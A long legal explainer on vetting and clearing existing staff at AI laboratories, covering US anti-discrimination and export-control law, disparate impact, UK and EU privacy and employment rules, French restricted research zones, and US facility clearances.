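Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, which means the country that a person or their ancestors came from. The ban covers hiring, firing and the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment" (42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2). Employers also can't "limit, segregate, or classify" staff by national origin in a way that harms their prospects. Access tiers classify staff, so a company that puts a researcher in a lower tier because she was born in Iran is probably breaking the law, even if her pay and title stay the same. Title VII protects visa holders as well as citizens.

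Citizenship status is a person's current legal standing, so a Canadian citizen born in Shanghai has Canadian citizenship but Chinese national origin. Section 1324b, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act, bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. According to the U.S. Code's *§ 1324b* (2020), the main protected groups are US citizens and nationals, permanent residents, refugees and asylees. People on temporary visas, such as the H-1B and O-1 visas that many AI researchers hold, are not on the list. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually five years after getting a green card, although export law still treats them like citizens.

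Section 1981 dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and gives everyone in the country the same right to make and enforce contracts, including employment contracts, that white citizens have. Courts interpret "race" under this law to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics. Many also apply the law to private employers who discriminate against people because they aren't citizens (alienage), though courts have disagreed about this. The employee has to prove intent, but Title VII's limits on damages don't apply.

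| Researcher | National origin (Title VII) | Citizenship status (section 1324b) | Section 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in Iran | Protected | Protected | Race |
| Recent permanent resident, refugee or asylee | Protected | Protected | Race, and alienage in many courts |
| Permanent resident for ten years who never applied for citizenship | Protected | Not protected | Race, and alienage in many courts |
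| Researcher on a work visa | Protected | Not protected | Race, and alienage in many courts |

A laboratory that reserved its weight-custodian jobs for US citizens would raise questions under all three laws. If it rejected a refugee who applied from outside, it would probably violate section 1324b, which lets an employer prefer a citizen over a foreigner only when the two are equally qualified. The section protects current employees less, because it covers hiring and discharge but doesn't mention reassignment. If the laboratory moved a permanent resident out of one of these jobs and into another role, she would have to rely mainly on the other two laws.

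Title VII would help her only if the citizenship rule discriminated by national origin. The EEOC (2004), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, said in an informal letter that the law allows a citizenship requirement unless it "has the purpose or effect" of discriminating on that basis. A rule that removed 30 Chinese and Indian researchers and one Norwegian might have that effect.

### The national security exceptions

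Section 703(g) of Title VII, the national security exception, lets an employer refuse someone a position, or discharge them from it, if two conditions are met. The position or the premises must be subject to a national security requirement under a security program based on a federal statute or an executive order, and the person must have failed to meet that requirement.

Section 1324b has its own exception for discrimination by citizenship status when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or when the attorney general decides that it is essential for an employer to do business with a government agency. The exception doesn't cover discrimination by national origin.

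A tier system that a company adopts voluntarily qualifies for neither exception, because no statute or executive order obliges a company to follow the SL5 standard. Both exceptions depend on who imposed the requirement, even if the company sincerely believes, perhaps rightly, that it is protecting the country.

Joining one of the NSPM-11 partnerships probably wouldn't change the answer, because the White House set no conditions for AI companies' employees. If an agency privately advised a company to move a researcher off a project, the company would still be making the decision. A signed agreement requiring government vetting for certain jobs would put the company in a better position, especially if the agreement named the statute or order behind the requirement.

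The answer would be different for jobs covered by a contract for classified work. Those jobs require a personnel clearance under a program based on an executive order, and the government generally grants clearances only to US citizens. The company could remove someone who didn't get a clearance, and both exceptions would probably protect it, but only for those jobs. If 40 people worked on the contract and the company applied the citizenship rule to all 300 people in its top two tiers, the other 260 could still sue.

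A formal directive protects a company only for actions the directive covers. Lutnick's order did not cover permanent residents, so it would not have protected Anthropic if the company had locked out its green-card holders as a precaution. A company would also be unprotected if it kept its foreign staff out after the government withdrew such an order.

It can be unclear whether an agency's instruction has enough legal force to justify a citizenship requirement. The EEOC wrote its 2004 letter to someone in the courier business after the State Department announced that only US citizens could handle passports for courier and visa companies. The EEOC's lawyers wrote that such a rule doesn't violate Title VII if a federal statute or executive order imposes it for national security, but they did not say whether the announcement met that test. An AI company that receives a similar instruction should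 ask the agency to name its legal authority in writing before reassigning anyone.

### Asking about nationality for export control

Export control rules require an employer to know which employees are foreign persons, and often which country they come from, before it shares controlled technology with them. But an employer that asks in the wrong way can violate section 1324b.

According to the Justice Department, until at least September 2021 General Motors required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. The company was trying to comply with export law, but permanent residents can see controlled technology without a license, so it had no export reason to demand their passports. From July 2019 to May 2021, it also merged its export screening with the Form I-9 process, in which every US employer checks that a new employee may legally work. As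 a result, it demanded specific documents from newly hired noncitizens, who have a right to choose which of the accepted documents to show.

General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000 in civil penalties, retrain its staff, separate the two processes and accept government monitoring. It did not admit wrongdoing (van der Luit-Drummond, 2023, *General Motors settles DoJ claims of immigration-related bias*). The penalty is small for a carmaker, but an AI company could easily make the same mistake. *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (Covington, 2024) describes continuing investigations of companies that misread export rules in this way.

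The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains how employers can ask about citizenship and immigration status. Under this guidance, an employer screens only people whose positions involve controlled items, tells them why it wants the information, and makes clear that permanent residents, refugees and asylees have the same access as citizens. The employer also keeps export documents separate from I-9 files and writes nothing about export control on the I-9 itself.

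The Justice Department warns employers to use I-9 records generally only to check permission to work, which rules them out as a quick way to sort thousands of existing staff, as Anthropic suddenly had to do. The documents in those records often don't reveal citizenship anyway, because an employee can show a driver's license and a Social Security card instead of a passport. A company can start with the visa files of people it has sponsored, but it should ask everyone else afresh.

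An employer can check in two stages whether it needs an export license for an employee. It first asks whether the employee belongs to any of the groups that need no license, without asking which one. Only those who answer no have to give their citizenship, along with any former citizenships if the work falls under ITAR. For example, a permanent resident from Iran answers yes and proves it with a green card, and doesn't have to produce an Iranian passport.

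A vetting questionnaire may still ask about foreign citizenship for security reasons, as the government's does. Asking everyone in the tier, including people born in the United States, is much safer than repeating General Motors' mistake of demanding passports only from noncitizens.

Section 1324b also protects Americans. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had favored temporary visa holders over US workers (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million to settle DOJ allegations*). The allegations concerned jobs in the PERM program, in which an employer tests whether qualified Americans are available before it sponsors a foreign employee for a green card. OpenAI allegedly left these jobs off its careers website and made people apply on paper. Facebook had earlier agreed to a $14 million settlement over its visa and green-card practices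 (Bloomberg Government, *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch*).

These cases matter for vetting because a green card removes the need for an export license. A laboratory that wants to keep its foreign researchers on controlled projects has a strong reason to sponsor them quickly, and the government is watching for employers who rig that process. The EEOC also published a document titled "Discrimination Against American Workers Is Against the Law" in November 2025, according to McCants-Goldman (2025), in *EEOC Publishes Guidance on Discrimination Against American Nationals in Employment*.

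### When a neutral question falls on one group

A company can also violate Title VII without intending to discriminate. A neutral practice that falls more heavily on one protected group than on others is said to have a disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognized this kind of violation in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. Congress added a version of the rule to Title VII in 1991.

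The question about foreign contacts is the part of vetting most likely to cause trouble. In the hypothetical laboratory, 100 of the 300 people in the top two tiers are of Chinese origin. The laboratory asks everyone whether they are in regular contact with any citizen of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An adjudicator reviews everyone who says yes and removes one in five of them from sensitive work, whatever their background.

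| | Chinese origin | Everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged by the question | 50 (50%) | 20 (10%) |
| Lose access | 10 (10%) | 4 (2%) |
| Keep access | 90 (90%) | 196 (98%) |

Staff of Chinese origin are flagged by the question, and lose access, five times as often as other staff, although the adjudicator treated every flagged person alike. Whether this looks bad in court depends partly on whether the lawyers compare the rates at which staff lose access or the rates at which they keep it. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a gap as evidence of disparate impact if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Here 90% of staff of Chinese origin keep access, compared with 98% of other staff. The first rate is 92% of the second, so the laboratory passes that test. But under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also be evidence if it is statistically significant.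 If the laboratory had picked the 14 people at random, the chance of ten or more being of Chinese origin would have been less than 1 in 200.

In court, the case would go through three steps:

1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes the gap. Here that is the contacts question.
2. The company shows that the question is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
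3. If it succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the company refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less impact.

An alternative might be to ask whether anyone has paid the employee for outside work or asked them for confidential information. If that question flagged six of the 100 staff of Chinese origin and eight of the other 200, the flag rates would be 6% and 4%. It would be hard to show that this question works as well. Contact with relatives abroad is weak evidence of theft, but a foreign government can pressure those relatives, and the narrower question would miss that. Nobody has data on how well either question identifies thieves at AI companies, so much depends on which side has the burden of proof. The company may well lose if it has to prove that its question is necessary, and the employee will probably lose if they have to prove that the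 alternative is equally effective.

### The federal retreat

The federal government now wants to put most of that burden on the employee. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate-impact theory in their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they penalize employers for unequal results without regard to intent.

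The Office of Legal Counsel's main concern is that employers will discriminate to avoid being sued. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself illegal. The Office would therefore use disparate impact only to expose practices that probably hide deliberate bias. On its reading, an employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that background checks are related to the job. An employee who proposes an alternative would also have to show that it is equally effective, including in cost. The laboratory's question about contacts would almost certainly survive a disparate-impact challenge under this reading.

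The EEOC has begun to act on this view. On October 28, 2026, it voted 2–1 to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional bias in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

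A company would be rash to drop its precautions because of this opinion. Lawyers differ on how many agencies it binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all of them, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC. On either account, it does not bind the courts. Employees can still bring their own claims, as *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) points out. The office's reading is also hard to reconcile with the words "business necessity", since many practices are rational without being necessary. The Supreme Court may eventually adopt that reading, but it would be risky for a company to design its vetting on that assumption.

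The federal opinion doesn't affect disparate-impact claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers national origin and ancestry. The state also still bans automated systems that discriminate through a proxy.

### Designing the checks to lower the risk

The safest starting point is to ask everyone in a tier the same questions. If a security chief worried about Chinese espionage starts with the Chinese staff, that is intentional discrimination, and business necessity is no defense to it under Title VII. Investigators will spend some time on people without foreign ties, but most of the spies in the PERSEREC data were native born.

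The criteria should focus as far as possible on conduct, such as hiding a second job, taking money from a foreign military university or failing to report a request for code, rather than on circumstances such as having parents in Wuhan. A company can still treat some countries as greater threats than others. It can give more weight to a paid post in China than to one in Denmark, provided that the weight is the same whoever holds the post. To test this, it can change the researcher's name and birthplace in the file and ask whether the adjudicator would reach the same decision.

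Family abroad is the hardest case, because the risk of coercion is real but having relatives abroad is closely correlated with ancestry. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone has put pressure on the employee or their relatives, and to offer help to employees who report it, since those who expect to lose access for reporting a threat will probably keep quiet.

Adjudicators should write down their reasons before they act. Under Title VII, an employee can establish a violation by showing that national origin was "a motivating factor", even if the company had other, valid reasons. The company can defend a reason such as "Did not disclose paid work for a competitor", but "Strong ties to China" exposes it to a lawsuit and gives the next reviewer very little information. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* advises employers to keep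 documenting the business necessity of their screening despite the federal retreat from disparate-impact liability.

The company should also count how often each question flags each group. If a question flags one group much more often than another, the company should rewrite it or drop it for everyone. The company shouldn't set a more lenient threshold for the group flagged more often, because Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by national origin on employment-related tests, and a scored questionnaire might count as such a test.

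Export screening should be kept separate from personnel vetting, with different staff and different files. A visa holder who can't see a controlled design has not been judged untrustworthy, and she can return to the work once a license is granted or she gets a green card. If the laboratory records her exclusion as a vetting result, a manager who later considers her for a custodian job may mistake it for a security concern.

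## Checking existing staff in the United Kingdom and the European Union

An American AI company can't send its researchers in London, Paris, Zurich or Munich the vetting forms it uses in San Francisco. US law on background checks relies largely on disclosure and the employee's signed consent. European law gives that consent little weight and requires the company to justify each piece of information it asks for. Each country also has its own rules on criminal records, dismissal and staff representation. A company that wants one worldwide policy would have to write it for the strictest country, and would then check its American staff less thoroughly than US law allows.

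### Why consent is weak

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organization to have a legal basis for handling personal data. Consent is one basis, but only if the person gives it freely and can withdraw it without being penalized. A researcher who would lose her project by refusing can't consent freely, so European regulators are very reluctant to accept employees' consent to vetting. The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, so employers there face the same problem.

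Companies usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The company must have a real need, the check must be necessary to meet it, and the employee's interests must not outweigh it. In *Data protection and recruitment*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, advises employers to carry out an assessment before relying on this basis. That guidance is for job applicants, but the same test applies to current staff. A company could probably pass the test when checking someone who can copy model weights. It would struggle to justify giving a receptionist the "Private SF-86", which the SL5 standard applies to everyone.

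The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, ethnicity, religion, politics and sex life, so an employer needs more than a legitimate interest to ask about them. This makes the government form's questions about mental health treatment as hard to use in Europe as in California.

Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a company can handle data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorizes it. The company therefore has to find an authorizing law in each country, and French and German law may differ. Switzerland is outside the EU, but its Code of Obligations also limits employers to data that concerns an employee's fitness for the job or is necessary to carry out the contract.

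### Criminal records and government vetting in the UK

In England and Wales, an employer can ask for a basic check from the Disclosure and Barring Service for any job. It shows only unspent convictions, those too recent or too serious for the law to disregard. Deeper checks are reserved for listed jobs, such as work with children, and AI research isn't on the list. It is a crime for an employer to get around this limit by making staff use their privacy rights to request their own police files.

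Even before a basic check, the employer must complete a formal assessment of the effect on people's privacy, because ICO's *Pre-employment vetting of candidates* treats the use of criminal records in vetting as high risk in most circumstances. The law firm CMS expects many employers to struggle to justify collecting criminal records at all. The SL5 standard's periodic criminal checks on all staff would be hard to defend in London, since the company would have to explain why it needs to check an accountant's criminal record every 18 months.

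Government vetting could find more, but a company can't simply order it. UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* states that the government returns any application without a registered sponsor, usually a human resources officer or the company's security controller, who must confirm that the role requires clearance. Contractors request clearance during the government contracting process. A Google DeepMind researcher in London who does no government work would therefore have no obvious way to get clearance, however sensitive the model they work on.

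### Nationality and the Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. A London laboratory that barred Chinese citizens from accessing its model weights would be committing direct discrimination, and it couldn't defend this by showing a good business reason.

A UK employer accused of nationality discrimination could try a defence under section 192 of the Equality Act 2010, which permits an act done to safeguard national security if the act is proportionate. Unlike the exception in Title VII, section 192 doesn't require a government security program, so a private company can rely on it. But the company would have to show that it was protecting national security rather than its own trade secrets, and explain why individual review or a two-person rule wouldn't have been enough. The defence would probably fail for a ban on a whole nationality, but it would have a better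 chance if the company had removed one researcher after a specific warning from the security services.

American export orders can put a company in breach of British law. The June order on Anthropic's models covered all foreign persons, which in a London office means nearly everyone, including the British staff. A company that obeyed such an order by letting only its American employees in London use a model would be treating the others worse because of their nationality. A duty under US law is probably not a defense by itself, and section 192 probably does not cover another country's national security. The safest response is to turn the model off for the whole office. EU law similarly forbids employers to treat workers from other member states worse because of their nationality.

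### Changing a British contract

A British employer can't change an employment contract without the employee's agreement. If the contract has no vetting clause, the company should ask the employee to accept one, perhaps in exchange for a payment or new shares. This agreement is separate from consent under the GDPR, so even if it is valid, the company still needs a legal basis for each check.

If the company imposes vetting without an employee's agreement, the employee may be able to resign and claim constructive dismissal, where the law treats a resignation as a dismissal because the employer seriously broke the contract. Much depends on how intrusive the checks are. A new identity check is unlikely to justify resigning, but interviewing a researcher's friends about his drinking might.

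The company can also dismiss people who refuse, with or without an offer to rehire them on new terms. The usual legal ground is "some other substantial reason", a catch-all category in the Employment Rights Act 1996. The company needs a sound business reason for the change, and an employment tribunal decides whether it acted reasonably. The tribunal would look at whether the company consulted staff, took their objections seriously and considered moving them to jobs that didn't need vetting. A company that proposes to dismiss 20 or more people at one site within 90 days must also consult their representatives, even if it plans to rehire them all.

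Most incumbents have the two years' service now required for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. That minimum is due to fall to six months in January 2027, but the removal of the cap on compensation, due at the same time, matters more to them. A researcher who lost a large block of unvested shares could then claim far more.

### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them, whether or not they belong to a union. The company needs the council's agreement before it introduces a staff questionnaire, sets general criteria for assessing employees, or installs technical systems that can monitor their behavior or performance. A works council in Munich could therefore negotiate over the vetting form, the adjudication criteria and the insider-risk software.

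The council can't block these measures forever, because a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides if the two sides can't agree. The council also can't approve anything the GDPR forbids. But negotiations could easily take months, so a company that has promised to vet everyone by a fixed date should start them early. An office without a works council could also face delays, because announcing background checks gives staff a good reason to elect one.

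### EU laws that call for background checks

Two EU directives from 2022 provide for background checks, but neither was written for AI developers. NIS2, on cybersecurity, requires the organizations it covers to take "human resources security" measures. A 2024 regulation made under NIS2 adds background checks, where a role calls for them, at cloud providers, data centers, search engines and some other digital businesses. The regulation covers Google because of its cloud and search businesses. A subsidiary that does only research might also come under NIS2 if it is large enough, because the directive covers organizations whose main goal is applied research for commercial use. But the 2024 regulation doesn't cover these research organizations.

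The Critical Entities Resilience Directive is meant to keep essential services such as power and water running. It lets operators chosen by national governments request background checks on people in sensitive roles, including current staff. AI development isn't one of its sectors, and the article on background checks doesn't apply to digital infrastructure.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's measures against insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who have or might obtain access to model weights. The checks therefore cover existing staff who already have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but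 Meta refused.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) adds that a company can show compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026. A voluntary code isn't the kind of law that Article 10 of the GDPR requires, so a company that signs it still needs authority under national law to check criminal records. It can more easily confirm identities, past jobs and outside interests.

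### France's restricted research zones

France has gone further than most countries in vetting researchers who do unclassified work. Since 2012 it has placed many laboratories in restricted zones (*zones à régime restrictif*, or ZRR), which nobody may enter to work without authorization. Entering without permission can be punished with six months in prison and a €7,500 fine. Logging in remotely also counts as access.

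A ministry scores a laboratory from 0 to 3 on each of four risks: harm to France's economic interests, help to foreign armed forces, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism. Any score above zero makes the laboratory a protected unit, and the ministry can then create a zone inside it. An ordinary computer science laboratory can qualify because economic harm is one of the four risks.

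#### Applying the rules to laboratories already running

The laboratory has to decide where to draw the zone's boundary. Lepage (2012) reported that the managers of a laboratory in Nancy put every office and experiment room inside the zone but left the corridors open because students had to pass through them. They chose not to divide the laboratory by research topic, which would have put colleagues under different rules and made it harder for them to work together. As a result, the zone included people whose work may not have been sensitive.

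In France, new staff need a favorable opinion from the ministry before they start work in a restricted zone. For people who had access to the premises before the zone existed, the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2024-430 du 14 mai 2024* (2024), in force since January 2025, treats their first application as approved by the ministry. The head of the institution must still list these people and send the ministry their details, and the minister can withdraw the presumed approval at any time.

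The French government's *Instruction interministérielle relative à la mise en œuvre du dispositif de protection* (2025) limits authorization to five years. The assumption covers only the first application, so incumbents need an actual decision to renew. The ministry can ask about foreign travel in the past five years, second homes, a spouse's nationality and employer, and parents' nationality. Researchers must also report new foreign ties as they arise, including grants and prizes.

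In effect, incumbents get provisional access while the ministry works through their files.

If the ministry doesn't answer within two months, its silence counts as a negative opinion. When the system began, silence counted as approval, as Grintchenko (2012) explained to universities in *Protection du potentiel scientifique et technique*. The head of the institution must follow a negative opinion and doesn't have to give the researcher any reasons. If the security services have investigated, even the head learns only their overall conclusion. The researcher can appeal to the administration or a court within two months, but may have to do so without knowing the accusation, which makes it difficult to rebut.

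#### How researchers objected

Opposition began early. SNCS-FSU's *Arrêt immédiat des procédures de création de zones à régime restrictif (ZRR)* (2014), a statement by a researchers' union, reports that the research minister had obtained a moratorium on new zones in public research by the start of 2014, but the moratorium did not last.

*Les zones à régime restrictif (ZRR)* (Villani and Longuet, 2019) summarizes hearings that the French Parliament's science office held in 2019. Life scientists had largely accepted the restricted zones. Some laboratories valued the state's help in screening recruits, which they couldn't do themselves, and found that a zone reassured industrial partners. Mathematicians and computer scientists were much more hostile, partly because the threat to their work was less obvious.

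The most useful criticism for an AI company came from Jean-Marc Jézéquel, who ran IRISA, a large computer science laboratory. He compared a public laboratory to a leaky bucket and argued that restricting access to the premises would plug the small holes, such as stolen laptops, but leave the large ones open. In 2016 his laboratory had 239 people on fixed-term contracts and 157 interns, and published about 1,000 articles. He wanted strong protection for the few sensitive programs, machines and datasets, and light rules for everyone else. An AI company has fewer large holes because it publishes less and can keep its weights in one place, but his proposal closely resembles rating assets before people.

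Villani and Longuet, both members of parliament, agreed that the government had applied the system too rigidly. They recommended an appeals panel with a scientist, a security official and an independent lawyer. Parliament's office never followed this up, according to Le Snesup (2025), the magazine of a university teachers' union. By 2024 there were 931 zones, including 201 created the year before. The union also reported intrusive inquiries into staff members' lives, access restrictions even on permanent employees, and colleagues who used the procedure to obstruct one another's foreign collaborations. The union is campaigning against the zones and gave no numbers for these complaints.

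The dispute intensified in 2026. The computer science section of the national universities council opposed the zones by 53 votes to none, with three abstentions (Conseil National des Universités, Section 27, *Motion relative aux Zones à Régime Restrictif (ZRR)* (2026)). Its members complained that slow approvals drive away the best foreign candidates. In March the government asked an advisory council on higher education about a draft law that would have universities propose lists of researchers whose sensitive skills might interest foreign powers. The advisory council rejected the measures by 53 votes to six (Le Snesup, 2026).

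#### What is known about refusals

The best public figures come from Villani and Longuet, who obtained them from the official in charge. The figures cover about 9,400 applications that the research and education ministries handled in 2018.

| | French applicants | Foreign applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applications | More than 5,000 | Nearly 4,000 |
| Negative opinions | 7 (about 0.1%) | 149 (3.8%) |
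| Approved with reservations | 19 (about 0.4%) | 301 (7.7%) |
| Average wait | 16 days | 34 days |

The ministries turned down very few people, but foreigners were more than 25 times as likely as French applicants to get a negative opinion. The official said that investigators studied each case and didn't decide by nationality alone, except for applicants from states suspected of spreading weapons. Outsiders can't check this or tell how many of the 149 posed a threat, because the ministries don't publish their reasons. The figures also leave out anyone a laboratory never put forward. Le Snesup warned that some managers may avoid candidates of certain nationalities or ethnic origins to escape a refusal, which would make the refusal rate look lower than it is.

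The figures don't separate existing staff from newcomers, which is the main gap for a company planning to vet people it already employs. There appears to be no public count of researchers who lost access to a laboratory where they already worked.

An AI company in Paris can choose whether to join the system, because private laboratories enter it by agreement with a ministry. A company that joined would have its researchers checked by the French intelligence services, a check it can't buy. In return, it would have to remove any researcher the ministry rejected, possibly without learning why. An American company would also give a foreign government detailed information about its staff and a veto over who works on its models.

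## How a company gains a facility clearance after it is already running

A facility clearance is a US government decision that a company is eligible to do classified work. An American company can't apply for one itself, whereas a private laboratory in Paris can ask a ministry to bring it into France's vetting system, the nearest equivalent. The American company must have a sponsor and a genuine need to see classified information. Even then, the government vets only the people who need that information, so most existing staff carry on as before.

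The government grants a facility clearance to a company rather than a building, and it looks mainly at who owns and runs the company. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also investigates individuals, oversees an estimated 90 to 95% of US classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026) by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO puts the number of cleared facilities at more than 12,500.

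### Finding a sponsor

The sponsor must be a federal agency or an already cleared contractor, as with a personnel clearance, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage, but only if the company needs to see classified information to take part.

An AI laboratory can't use a facility clearance just to have the government investigate the people who handle its weights. DCSA drops applications based on a need for background investigations. In *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones quotes a DCSA handbook, which says that such a need "is not the same as a requirement to access classified information".

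The sponsorship rule also creates a circular problem for newcomers, who may struggle to win a military contract without hearing classified details of what the military wants. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a way around this in September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that the unit will give selected companies a low-cost prototype contract and sponsor them. If DCSA approves, the unit will hold the clearance for the company for more than a year. The program is meant for startups and other small businesses, so it would suit a young AI company better than OpenAI or Google.

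### Disclosing owners and foreign influence

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to send its governance documents and forms, including Standard Form 328, which covers foreign interests. According to Jones, DCSA returns 67% of packages because something is missing. Often the company has sent a chart of its managers instead of the chart DCSA needs, which traces its owners up to whoever controls the ultimate parent. An AI company with a controlling nonprofit, several classes of shares and large investments from its suppliers has a more complicated ownership chart than most companies.

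DCSA uses the form to judge whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under the rule in eCFR, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct it in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. Such a company gets no access to classified information until it adopts measures that satisfy DCSA. The usual measures for foreign shareholders depend on how much power their shares carry.

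| Foreign investor's position | Measure | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| No right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the investor and certifies every year that it can't reach classified information |
| A board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a voice but not a board majority, and the company may need a separate government finding to see Top Secret material |
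| Effective control, with the investor giving up its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the investor's shares, and the company's access has no special limits |

Suppose the invented laboratory described earlier wins a contract to adapt its model for a classified Pentagon network. A foreign government's investment fund owns 8% of the laboratory's shares and appoints one of its nine directors. The laboratory would probably need a security control agreement and a new outside director. If the fund gave up its seat, a board resolution might be enough.

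Foreign influence can also come from loans and customers. DCSA can ask a company to change a loan agreement, reduce its reliance on foreign income, or physically separate the team that does classified work. AI companies sell to customers all over the world, so just listing these ties could take them a long time. NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors, heard in March that companies take months to answer one question on the form, about agreements with foreign persons. Contractors asked DCSA to narrow the question.

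### Clearing some managers and excluding others

The company must fill three security posts. A senior management official, often the chief executive, is accountable for the classified work and can't delegate that accountability. A facility security officer runs the protective measures, and an insider-threat official runs a program to gather and report signs that an employee might do harm. One person can hold more than one of these posts. Each official needs a clearance at the same level as the company's own, and all are US citizens except in rare cases.

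Other directors, executives and majority owners with authority over the company also count as key managers. DCSA decides which of them need clearances and lets the board formally exclude the rest. By day 45, according to Jones, the company must request investigations of those who need clearances and submit their fingerprints. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution stating, in set wording, that the person "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" classified information. The board also affirms that the person's position doesn't allow them to harm the company's work on classified contracts.

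A passive investor's representative could easily fit that description, but a foreign chief scientist who decides what the company builds would be harder to exclude.

A company can sometimes avoid the problem by creating a subsidiary to do all the classified work. A related federal rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, then lets the government exclude the parent company from access to classified information. An AI company with a foreign chief executive could therefore appoint a cleared American to run the subsidiary, though the government would still consider whether the parent posed a risk.

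### How long it takes

DCSA does not publish an average time for facility clearances. *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide on Cooley GO, estimates three to six months. Clearing the people and preparing the building can take longer.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---:|
| Facility clearance | Typically 3 to 6 months |
| Secret clearance for an employee | 197 days on average |
| Top Secret clearance for an employee | 243 days on average |
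| Accreditation of a secure facility | 12 to 18 months |

The averages for employees come from DCSA's latest figures for contractors, reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* gives much lower government-wide figures, 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret, but it counts only the fastest 90% of cases. The slowest tenth probably includes many people who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives, as AI researchers often do, so an AI company should plan around the DCSA averages.

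Investigators were the bottleneck in the invented laboratory, but in the federal system adjudication now takes longer than investigation. An average Top Secret case takes 97 days to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. DCSA told NISPPAC in March that it had completed so many investigations that a backlog of 12,000 cases had built up at adjudication. Nearly all of these people will pass, since 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably.

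DCSA can grant a company an interim clearance before the full process is finished, and interim access for the company's American staff can normally last up to a year. DCSA can also process employees who need classified access for a bid while it is still deciding on the company.

The government has promised faster facility clearances. In its plan for 2026 to 2028, DCSA (2026) aims to decide 90% of cases within 14 days of receiving the package and the rest within 30. Blake Moore, DCSA's chief operating officer, said in September that startups in a new rapid program were already getting clearances five to six times faster because the agency now works on several requirements at once (Vincent). No baseline has been published, so outsiders can't convert that speedup into days.

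### The few employees who get vetted

A company can request a personnel clearance only for an employee who needs classified information to do work under a contract. It must keep the number of requests to a minimum and can't use them "to establish a cache of cleared employees".

Suppose 40 of the laboratory's engineers work on the Pentagon contract. With the three required officials and five other executives, 48 people need clearances, or 1.2% of the 4,000 staff. The other 3,952 get no investigation, including any of the 60 weight custodians who don't work on the contract.

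The laboratory also learns little about the 48 from the clearance process. Its security officer can read their questionnaires only to check that they are complete, and can't share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. If an engineer lists a brother in a foreign ministry, the laboratory can't use that answer to decide whether she should handle its commercial weights. It does find out whether the government granted, refused or suspended her clearance.

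Most noncitizens can't get a clearance. A green card doesn't help, although it does under export law. The government can grant a foreign employee a limited access authorization, but only for a specific contract. The person must have rare skills that are urgently needed for that contract, and no suitable American can be readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request.

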